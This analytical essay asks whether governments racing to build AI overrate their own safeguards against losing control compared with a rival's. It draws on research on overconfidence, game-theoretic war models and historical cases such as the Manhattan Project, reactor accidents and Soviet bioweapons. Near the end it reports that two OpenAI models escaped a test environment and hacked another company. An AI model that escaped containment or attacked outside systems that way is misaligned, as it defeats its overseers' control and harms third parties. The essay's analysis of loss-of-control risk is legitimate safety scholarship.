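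Suppose a government asks its officials in briefings whether their own safeguards will hold and whether a rival's will fail. If the officials privately put the risk of failure at about 20 percent for both projects, and the wording adds five points to each answer, they will say that their own safeguards have an 85 percent chance of holding and that the rival's have a 25 percent chance of failing. Their answers then imply a 15 percent risk for their own project and a 25 percent risk for the rival's, a 10-point gap that comes entirely from the wording.

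The survey measured quick intuitions, but officials put more effort into real decisions. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later analysis, and that leaders often decide without much analysis anyway. For instance, senior members of the George W. Bush administration simply assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after the invasion. The results may not apply to countries outside NATO and its partners, such as China.

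Studies of intelligence analysts' written judgments have found more mixed results. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's analysis of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. A third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. So working for a state does not make people overconfident in everything they write. But analysts of nuclear proliferation could learn from seeing which countries went on to build weapons, and there is no such record yet for superintelligence.

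### Confidence and aggression in a war game

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, tested whether overconfident people are also more aggressive. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon describe the experiment in *Hawkish Biases* (2009). People from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, each ran an imaginary country. Before playing, they ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash. The researchers paid them for taking part and promised a bonus for winning. Players could win using several strategies.

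Players generally expected to do better than they did, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. Rankings avoid the problem Harris and Hahn identified in Weinstein's scale, because the average of the players' true ranks is always the middle rank.

An unprovoked attack somewhat resembles breaking an agreement that everyone else is keeping. However, the players were not officials and had little to lose, and a taste for risk might have caused both their high self-rankings and their attacks. They were also judging their chances of beating other people, not their control over a dangerous technology. A later experiment by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) is slightly more relevant because it measured people's confidence in their own policies. Those who were more confident that their policy would succeed chose more aggressive responses to hypothetical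 crises, but the experiment did not show that their confidence was mistaken.

### Do psychological biases favour hawks?

Kahneman and Renshon argue that almost all the biases psychologists have recently found favour hawkish choices, meaning more suspicion and aggression and less trust. They claim that these biases would make a leader who hears from a hawk and a dove find the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants. Several of the seven biases they discuss, besides optimism and the illusion of control, could affect an agreement on AI.

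One is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. The readers tended to think the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the position had been assigned. The error reverses when an opponent does something good. In interviews, political activists in five Middle Eastern countries attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character but friendly ones to circumstances. Officials who reason this way would see an accident at a rival's AI laboratory as proof of recklessness, and its safety measures as forced on it by outside pressure. Their rival-risk estimate would rise after the accident but hardly fall after the safety measures.

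Another bias, pseudo-certainty, could make secret racing look more useful than it is. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who survived this stage would get either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, but had to choose before the game began. Seventy-four percent chose the $30. When the same prospects appeared as a single step, a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, 58 percent preferred the $45. In the two-stage version, people chose as if they had already reached the second stage.

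Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israeli hawks' argument against returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s. Keeping the territory would help if war came, but returning it made war less likely. Similarly, a secret AI project would be useful if a rival were cheating. An official who focuses on that case may forget to ask how likely it is, or whether discovering the project would give the rival a reason to cheat.

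Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that the experiments they rely on did not involve conflict, and they say they found "no deep reason" for the pattern. They also admit that optimism can make leaders too hopeful about negotiations.

Some of the biases could help an AI agreement survive. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, which makes them reluctant to give up an AI programme but also inclines them to keep existing arrangements, including an agreement once it is in force. People also give small probabilities too much weight, so a minister who puts the risk of losing control at 2 percent might fear it more than that figure justifies.

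This caution could disappear if leaders thought they were already losing. Most people prefer a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. A government convinced that its rival was about to win a secret race might take a similar gamble. The biases therefore don't firmly predict whether a state would cheat, because that depends partly on whether its leaders feel secure.

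### What organisations do to the error

Governments make most important decisions in groups. Joshua Kertzer, Carly Wayne and colleagues ran experiments to test whether groups correct their members' hawkish biases, and found that groups were about as biased as individuals. Groups with a leader were about as biased as groups of equals, and diverse groups did no better than like-minded ones. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne says the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea for bad decisions.

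Friedman also cites studies in which working together reduced bias, particularly when members held different views and brought new information. But groups can also suppress unwelcome opinions, as Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of foreign-policy failures. Members who already agree can also push one another toward more extreme positions. A secret AI project would probably be prone to both problems, because secrecy limits how many people can review the work and those who think it too dangerous are unlikely to join.

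Specialist staff can help only if leaders use them well. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) compares the two Bush presidencies, in which many of the same officials served. George W. Bush's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse, while his father's experience restrained them. The study concludes that a seasoned team cannot make up for an inexperienced leader. This would matter with superintelligence because every leader would be inexperienced in dealing with it.

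Extra analysis can increase suspicion. In an experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of those players. Staff who study a rival's AI programme full-time might be vulnerable to the same effect.

Programme offices have a different problem, because they judge projects they chose to start. Research going back to a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw suggests that people are more likely to keep investing in a failing project if they started it themselves. The head of an AI project may therefore find reasons to continue after a worrying test result that would have led a newcomer to stop.

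Organisations also need to learn how often their judgments are wrong, but many avoid doing so. American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, partly because it might expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group Friedman surveyed said this kind of feedback was new to them.

Competition might also favour overconfident people. *Fortune Favours the Bold* describes a computer model in which states with different levels of confidence fight over resources. Overconfident states came to dominate, partly because they took opportunities that states that judged themselves accurately passed up. If careers work similarly, officials who overrate their projects may rise by attempting more and sometimes succeeding. But the model is about conquest rather than promotion, and overconfidence helps there because the gains from victories outweigh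 the losses from defeats. A state that lost control of a superintelligence might not be able to make up for it with later victories.

### Can two confident states both be rational?

Scholars who study the causes of war have long disagreed about whether two rivals can both stay confident without either reasoning badly. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, so that each expects to gain more by fighting than the other will concede. Political scientists call this mutual optimism.

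*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rational states would fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. But if each thinks its chance of winning is 70 percent, each expects 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon attributes such disagreements to private information. Each state knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and it can't credibly announce them, because a weak state would also claim to be strong.

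Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that rational states would see through their own optimism. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee.

Alice should refuse to play with a 4, even though it seems to give her a good chance. Bob will not agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, her 4 can at best tie. He should refuse to play with a 4 for the same reason. A 5 can then at best tie too, so both should also refuse to play with a 5. They would then play only if both had a 6, but that is a certain tie with a fee to pay, so they never play.

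Their general proof uses the same idea. Let *p* be a state's average chance of winning across all the situations in which war happens, *r* the share it would get from a settlement, and *c* its cost of fighting. If both states prefer war, then:

- *p*₁ ≥ *r*₁ + *c*₁
- *p*₂ ≥ *r*₂ + *c*₂

The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the lines gives 1 ≥ 1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂, which is impossible if war costs anything.

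The proof assumes that the two states start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since, that both know when war is about to happen, and that either can avoid war by settling. The proof still holds if leaders ignore bad news in certain ways, but it can fail if they start with different beliefs.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject the assumption about settling, objecting that it lets a state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight than accept the terms. In their own model, one state makes a single offer to a challenger without knowing the challenger's strength.

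Suppose a strong challenger would win 70 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent, and each side again loses 10 out of 100 by fighting. A strong challenger will accept 60, while a weak one will accept 20. Offering 60 guarantees peace, but offering 20 leaves the state with more on average if the chance of facing a strong challenger is below two-thirds. A rational state that thinks its opponent is probably weak will therefore offer 20. If the challenger is in fact strong, it refuses and they fight, so war happens in this model exactly when both sides are optimistic.

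Fey and Ramsay had already objected that in models of this kind the refusal reveals the challenger's strength, so the first state would then like to make a better offer, but the rules don't allow one. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), also by Fey and Ramsay, adds that when either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. The two pairs of authors partly disagree about what mutual optimism means, since Fey and Ramsay require it to last until the fighting starts. Both pairs agree that rational states can hold conflicting estimates for a time, but they disagree about whether those estimates survive once each side sees what the other is willing to do.

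A state can race secretly and without its rival's consent, so the rival may never see what the state is willing to do and has no evidence that its own estimates are wrong. Fey and Ramsay's proof therefore does not rule out a lasting difference in beliefs between rational states.

Two states can each estimate that their own AI project is safer than the other's without either making an error. Suppose that projects are equally likely to be careful, with a 10 percent risk of losing control, or careless, with a 50 percent risk. Each state knows which kind it has but not which kind its rival has. If both projects are careful, each state will estimate its own risk at 10 percent and its rival's at 30 percent, the average of the two possibilities. Each then has a belief gap of 20 percentage points.

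This requires each state to have real evidence about its own safeguards, to be unable to share that evidence convincingly, and to treat the rival's hidden safeguards as average instead of assuming the worst. Rational states could also disagree because they started with different views of how hard alignment is, though it is debatable whether that still counts as rational. Fey and Ramsay prove that a model of rational states with different starting beliefs is equivalent to one in which states start with the same beliefs but process information badly. They call the choice between these descriptions largely a matter of taste.

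Private information can explain why some states have a belief gap, but not why all of them would. In the example, a state with a careless project would estimate its own risk at 50 percent and its rival's at 30, so it would think its rival safer. Across all states, the gaps should average zero. If governments with careless projects also think their own AI is safer, at least some of them are misjudging their own evidence. Those governments matter most for deterrence, because a state that knew its own risk was 50 percent would have good reason to fear racing.

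## How did states judge their control of earlier dangerous technologies?

A state that knew its own AI project was careless would have good reason to fear racing, so it matters whether governments notice carelessness in their own programmes. Twentieth-century states built atomic bombs, power reactors, large nuclear arsenals and biological weapons, all of which could harm the state that built them. The records offer some evidence of how the people in charge judged their own control and their rivals'.

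### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion might set the air on fire. The worry, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, was that a fission bomb might heat the air so much that nuclei of nitrogen, the main ingredient of the atmosphere, would fuse and release enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too. The physicists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

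Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry seriously enough to travel to Michigan to see a superior, Arthur Compton, and they agreed that it needed more work. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the head of the Los Alamos theory division, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing both Teller and Oppenheimer. But nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that without those data the physicists could not call ignition impossible.

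Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the full argument in 1946, in a classified Los Alamos report known as LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if fusion adds energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They therefore calculated a safety factor at each temperature:

- safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

The fire dies out as long as the safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, stays above 1. Where the three physicists lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They estimated the chance of fusion from the full geometrical size of the nuclei, and they assumed that every fusion released as much energy as the most productive reaction. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, but a bomb heats the surrounding air to only a few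 million. The physicists still recommended further work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

That support came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing quantities. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and the others had assumed. By then the United States had been exploding atomic bombs for years. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why anyone wanted the data.

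Accounts conflict over how much risk the project's leaders would have accepted. The best-known figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces Buck's version, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in the 1970s, writing that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities". According to Horgan, Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations.

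Bethe is more reliable on the physics, and it is hard to see how a calculation like the one in LA-602 could have produced odds of three in a million. But Compton may well have had a limit like that in mind. He also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If he did have such a limit, it was more than 30,000 times stricter than the 10 percent chance of catastrophe that the United States accepts in Katzke and Futerman's example.

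The accounts also disagree on how worried people still were about igniting the atmosphere by the first test, in July 1945. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) write in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the physicists worried right up to the test. Bethe said that the possibility never came to mind that day, and that Enrico Fermi took bets on it as a joke. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. The people who had correctly calculated that it would not ignite seem to have been the calmest.

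Fear of a German bomb kept the project going before its scientists knew whether a bomb might destroy the world. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes Compton and Oppenheimer deciding that they had no choice but to press ahead while trying to quantify the risk. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Otto Frisch, a physicist whose memorandum with Rudolf Peierls launched the British programme, as saying that he started because the idea was fairly obvious and some German scientists had probably had it too. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, the year of the Berkeley meeting. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

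These scientists feared a rival's success. They had little reason to think their own bomb was less likely than a rival's to ignite the atmosphere, because whether air burns depends on the properties of nitrogen, not on how careful the bomb's builders are. Ord notes that if Teller had been right, a secret German test could have caused the disaster as easily as an American one. Control of an AI system, however, depends heavily on its developers' methods, so each side can believe its own are better.

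German leaders heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could continue without stopping, and got no definite answer. Speer's memoir describes Hitler as "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a glowing star, though Hitler also joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. Inside Science attributes the decision to end the German programme largely to logistics, so it is not a clear case of restraint out of fear.

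The American episode is good evidence that a state can seriously examine the risks of its own technology during a race. Some of the world's best physicists immediately investigated a colleague's alarming idea and reached the right answer. Ord credits them for this but criticises the conditions they worked in. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people checking the calculation wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently, and that another group could have been assigned to make the strongest case against going ahead.

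Ord cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954 as an example of what such a check might have caught. Los Alamos expected this hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. It yielded about three times as much because its designers had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would contribute no energy, when in fact it contributed more than the other. Ord argues that scientists who could miscalculate like this had not shown that the chance of a serious error about ignition was below 1 percent.

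The comparison is fair up to a point. The ignition calculation, unlike the Bravo calculation, had a built-in margin. But such a margin protects against wrong numbers for reactions people have thought of, and the Bravo scientists went wrong by dismissing a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This could not have ignited anything, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the air.

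The physicists could also state exactly what ignition required and show from known physics that a bomb would fall short. Nobody can yet calculate a safety factor for control of a superintelligence, so a government could assess its own system just as diligently and still not know whether to believe the result.

### Explaining away reactor accidents

Nuclear power is closer to AI in one respect, because its safety depends on designers, operators and regulators who can be better or worse than those in other countries. Serious accidents happened on both sides of the Cold War and later in Japan, so officials in each place had to explain why accidents elsewhere did not mean their own reactors were unsafe.

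After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Soviet commentators blamed American companies for putting profit before safety. Seven years later a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Western experts said that this type of reactor had no full containment building and could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, and that their own regulators would never have licensed it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 1989 that the accident called for no immediate changes to its rules. Japanese authorities assumed in their 1990 design guidelines that any loss of all alternating-current power would be short, so engineers did not need to plan for a long one. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off that power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant for days, and three reactors melted down.

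Much of what these officials said was true. Chernobyl's design was worse than Western ones, and the containment building at Three Mile Island kept most of the radioactive material inside. Their mistake was to conclude that because that particular accident could not happen in their country, no severe accident could. Each disaster had its own causes, so officials could always point to real differences between the plant that failed and their own.

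The sociologist John Downer calls the experts' side of this disowning an accident. In Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, the puzzle is why trust in official calculations of nuclear risk survived an event that they had made to look nearly impossible. To disown an accident is to explain it in a way that leaves that trust intact. Downer finds four ways of doing so in what officials, experts and journalists wrote about Fukushima:

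1. The assessment did not really fail. The American Nuclear Society suggested that one could call the plant a success, since nobody had designed it for a natural disaster on that scale.
2. The assessment failed, but it was unlike other assessments. A British civil servant wrote in an internal email that officials needed to present the events as part of the safety processes of a 1960s reactor.
3. The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules it relied on. Newspapers reported that the plant's operator had hidden safety breaches for years.
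4. The assessment was wrong, but experts have since corrected it. The American regulator admitted that it had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and began revising its methods.

Downer accepts that all four explanations contain some truth, and has cautioned elsewhere that examining the real ambiguity of complex technical claims is often more useful than accusing people of deception. But together, the four can explain away any accident. A plant's age, for instance, explains why it was vulnerable, but not why its assessors had called it safe.

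Other countries can discount an accident too, by deciding that it has nothing to teach them. Cook and Woods studied this in *Distancing Through Differencing*, after a chemical fire at a large high-technology factory. People who reviewed the fire focused on differences, some real and some imagined, between that site and their own. Staff at the factory had known of a similar fire at one of the company's plants abroad and had thought it irrelevant. After their own fire, workers in the same area of the same building blamed it on the other shift's lower skill. People can therefore discount accidents even within their own organization, but a rival government is easier to think of as different than a colleague on another shift, and less information is available about its accidents.

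Japan's official inquiry into Fukushima provides evidence that the country's nuclear industry discounted foreign accidents, and it may have encouraged other countries to discount Fukushima. In 2012 the parliamentary commission called the accident "man-made" and criticised the industry for failing to absorb the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It also said that the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed on safety measures that the United States ordered after the attacks of September 2001, and if the operator had adopted them. But the commission's chairman traced the disaster to "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", which gave readers in other countries an easy reason to feel safe. Downer observes that accounts of Fukushima often contrasted what went on "over there" with what went on "over here". American regulators, however, had guidelines for severe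 accidents but made training in them voluntary, and an audit after Fukushima found that plants had largely neglected them.

The accident record for nuclear power also allows a rough check of how well calibrated risk estimates were, which is not yet possible for superintelligence. Downer reports that an estimate often quoted before 2011 was one severe accident per reactor in 100,000 years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,000 years. If the estimate had been right for all of them, the expected number of severe accidents would have been 0.14. There had been three, counting Fukushima's three meltdowns as one. Reactor designs differ and three accidents is a small sample, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to bad luck.

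Discounting accidents can protect a belief like this from strong contrary evidence. An official might start out 90 percent sure that the figure is right and give the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that accidents are 20 times more common, which would mean an expected 2.8 accidents by 2011. Three accidents are so much more likely at the higher rate that the official should end up more than 98 percent sure of it. An official who sets aside each accident as a special case will still be at least 90 percent sure that the figure is right.

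A rival state's specialists may know more about the dangers of its technology than its officials admit. In 1992 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Soviet experts had seen warnings in reactors of the Chernobyl type, including an accident near Leningrad in 1975. Tests in Lithuania in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. Nobody had explained this properly to the operators at Chernobyl. The Soviet state therefore had private information that gave it reason to doubt its own safeguards, although in other cases such information could make confidence rational.

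Nuclear power is the historical case that comes closest to showing a belief gap between rivals, though most of the evidence is public statements that governments had political reasons to make. It also suggests that a gap could grow when a foreign accident raises officials' estimate of the risk abroad but not at home. If governments react to AI incidents the same way, an accident in a rival's laboratory will do little to make them worry about their own laboratories.

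### Whose nuclear weapons are safe?

Downer's sources for the contrast between "over there" and "over here" include Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied American weapons scientists. Gusterson's 1999 essay *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* examined the common Western belief that nuclear weapons are tolerable in the hands of the established powers but not in those of poorer countries. Defenders of this belief said that poorer countries could not afford the weapons, could not reliably deter one another, and lacked the technical and political maturity to look after them. Gusterson answered that the United States had the same failings.

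The best evidence on the technical point is in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), for which the political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for accidents and near-accidents. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other airfields. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

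In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

Sagan had expected the records to show that a well-run organisation can handle a very dangerous technology almost without failure, but they fitted better with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. As Downer summarises it, a sufficiently complex system offers billions of opportunities for billion-to-one accidents, so some will happen. Sagan also found that the military learned less from its close calls than it could have, partly because the units involved had reasons to hide them or blame individuals.

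American leaders knowingly accepted some of the danger. President Eisenhower gave commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although Stafford and colleagues note that he knew this increased the chance that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war. The government took the risk because it wanted to be able to fight even if communications failed. Later it reduced the risk with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using a warhead without a code.

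Some arsenals may still be less safe than others, as Sagan himself believed. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, he argued that many new nuclear states would lack money for safety devices, keep their programmes too secret for criticism, and give the armed forces too much say. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found an Iraqi bomb design so unstable that one of them worried about the bomb falling off a desk. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure many of its weapons and materials. Russian officials accepted the help, which suggests that they partly shared American concerns about their safeguards and makes those concerns more credible.

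However, wealth and experience are only an imperfect guide to how safely a state keeps its nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan are widely thought to have kept their warheads apart from their missiles for years, which makes an accidental launch much harder than with missiles on high alert. Britain's air-dropped nuclear bombs had no coded lock. The BBC reported in 2007 that crews armed them with a key like the one for a bicycle lock until the last bombs were retired in 1998.

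Western officials were therefore probably right that some newer arsenals had worse safeguards, but they were wrong if they took this as proof that their own were safe. Eisenhower's decision suggests that better information may not restrain states, because he understood the danger and thought the military advantage was worth the risk.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Of the four technologies, biological weapons are the closest parallel to secret racing. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The convention had no provision for inspections, so the Soviet government had little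 reason to expect to be caught.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat officials took it for granted that the Americans were cheating as well. They thought President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a trick. Alibek stopped believing this only in late 1991, when a Soviet delegation toured American sites and found no sign of an active weapons programme. The United States may have contributed to the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence fed Moscow false reports of a secret programme, hoping to make the Soviet Union waste money.

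Alibek had reasons to present the work as self-defence, and the belief may have been convenient for some of the colleagues who held it. But if the account is broadly right, the Soviet programme owed a good deal to a mistake about what a rival was building, as the Manhattan Project did. In neither case was the mistake about whether the rival could control it.

Soviet pathogens also endangered the Soviet Union itself, escaping from its laboratories several times, as Stafford and colleagues mention. The worst known release came in April 1979, when anthrax spores drifted out of a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. By Alibek's account, a worker had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved this in 1994 by mapping where the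 victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and livestock had died farther along the same line. By then, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the release, had acknowledged that the military was responsible.

After the accident, the authorities continued the programme and moved anthrax production to a remote site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where Alibek later directed work on a more potent version of the weapon. Secrecy made the accident easier for officials to tolerate, because they did not have to answer to the public for it. It also meant that few people inside the system could find out what had gone wrong and learn from it.

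The Soviet government kept breaking an agreement that banned its biological weapons work after that work had killed dozens of its own citizens in Sverdlovsk. It expected no serious penalty and believed that its rival was cheating too. The case is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that danger to the violator deters violations, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, and deaths from a leak are largely limited to people who breathe in the spores. Soviet leaders could tolerate such accidents without overestimating their control, if they thought the weapons were worth some lives. A leak of smallpox, which the programme also developed, could have been far worse, though vaccination offered some protection. The evidence doesn't show whether the leaders believed that their laboratories were safer than American ones.

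### Documented restraint

Biological weapons also provide the best-documented case of a state holding back partly because it feared what its own weapons might do. When Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, he warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. The country could also do without the weapons, because the armed forces doubted they would be useful in battle and it already had nuclear weapons. Its officials also did not want cheap weapons of mass destruction to spread to weaker states. The Soviet Union faced much the same danger within a few years of Nixon's decision but sped up its own programme, so the danger alone does not explain what either state did.

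Germany treated the Fukushima accident as a warning about its own reactors rather than discounting it. Chancellor Angela Merkel had recently extended the reactors' lives, but in 2011 the government decided to close them all by the end of 2022. Merkel said the accident had changed her view of the risk because it had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. Public opposition to nuclear power and an approaching state election also pushed the government toward closure. Germany had other sources of electricity, and no rival stood to dominate it by keeping reactors running. Most countries reacted differently. Downer reports that the number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction worldwide was 547 before the accident and 558 by early 2012.

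These histories cannot show how often states misjudge their own control. People remember Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk because something went wrong there. Historians have little to write about when a government assessed its safeguards correctly and had no accident, or quietly dropped a project because it looked too dangerous. Choosing cases by looking for disasters will therefore make officials look more overconfident than they usually are.

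All of the accidents were also survivable. Regulators rewrote their rules after Three Mile Island, and American engineers added locks and better safety devices to nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues regard loss of control as a new kind of danger, whereas states already know from earlier arms races that they can be overtaken by a rival or stumble into war. A state that lost control of a superintelligence might not be able to learn from the failure the way nuclear regulators learned from their accidents.

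An unsurvivable danger might instead make leaders more careful from the start. When Teller raised the possibility that an accident could end all human life, the Manhattan Project's scientists investigated it before they tested the bomb. It is impossible to know whether they would have stopped, because their calculations never gave them a reason to.

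## What do governments say about their own AI and their rivals' AI?

Historians can judge what the Manhattan Project's leaders believed from declassified reports and from interviews they gave years later. For AI, the record so far consists mostly of speeches, memos and social media posts addressed to voters, subordinates or foreign governments. Officials rarely mention probabilities, so readers have to infer how risky officials think their own or their rivals' AI is from remarks that usually had another purpose.

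Officials' remarks may show that they think their own AI is unlikely to escape control, that they think a rival's AI is likely to, that they fear the rival will succeed, or that they know about a danger and accept it. American officials express fear of a rival's success far more often than the other three. This is weak evidence that they think a rival's AI is more likely to escape control than their own, because a rival can dominate only with an AI it controls.

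### Accepting imperfect alignment

In a memo of 9 January 2026 setting out an AI strategy, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told senior military leaders to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

The memo is about adopting AI that companies already sell, and it does not mention superintelligence. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release and AI agents helping with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The memo does not define "alignment", which probably refers to military tools that do something other than what their users intended.

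The sentence also ranks two risks without giving the size of either. Suppose an official sees a 30 percent chance of a serious alignment failure and a 10 percent chance that moving slowly loses the country a major military advantage, but thinks losing the advantage would be ten times as bad. If an alignment failure counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.3 from misalignment and 1 from moving slowly. This official would agree with the memo despite thinking an alignment failure three times as likely as losing the advantage. The memo is therefore evidence that the department accepts the risk of misalignment, not that it thinks the risk is small. The same reasoning would not apply to superintelligence, because an army can withdraw a faulty tool and keep fighting but might be unable to withdraw a misaligned superintelligence.

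The memo's instructions may matter more than its most quoted sentence. They set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and list testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles to rapid use. The department will measure how fast it deploys AI, how much people use it, how AI affects missions and how "objective" the models are. The unclassified text includes no measure of how often a system acts against its operators' intentions. Without one, the department will have trouble finding out whether its confidence is justified. Friedman found the same lack of feedback among the officials in his surveys.

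Other parts of the same administration have been frank about the problem. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to predict and to use for national security. It recommends government research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. The admission applied to American AI as much as to anyone else's, and it did not help the plan's case, since the plan is mainly about winning a race.

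### Trump on control

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, a reporter asked President Trump about new controls on AI. According to Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026), Trump replied that the government was looking at them, that the United States was far ahead, and that "China has virtually no controls".

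This statement comes closer to a belief gap than any other American one. An American company had just lost control of its models for several days, and President Trump responded by pointing to China's lack of safeguards. But he seems to have used "controls" to mean legal restrictions on companies, since he went on to say that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China". On that reading, he was worried that China's lack of controls would help it go faster. He did not suggest that the lack of controls made Chinese AI more likely to escape. He also called something "freewheeling a little bit", though it is unclear whether he meant China or the AI industry.

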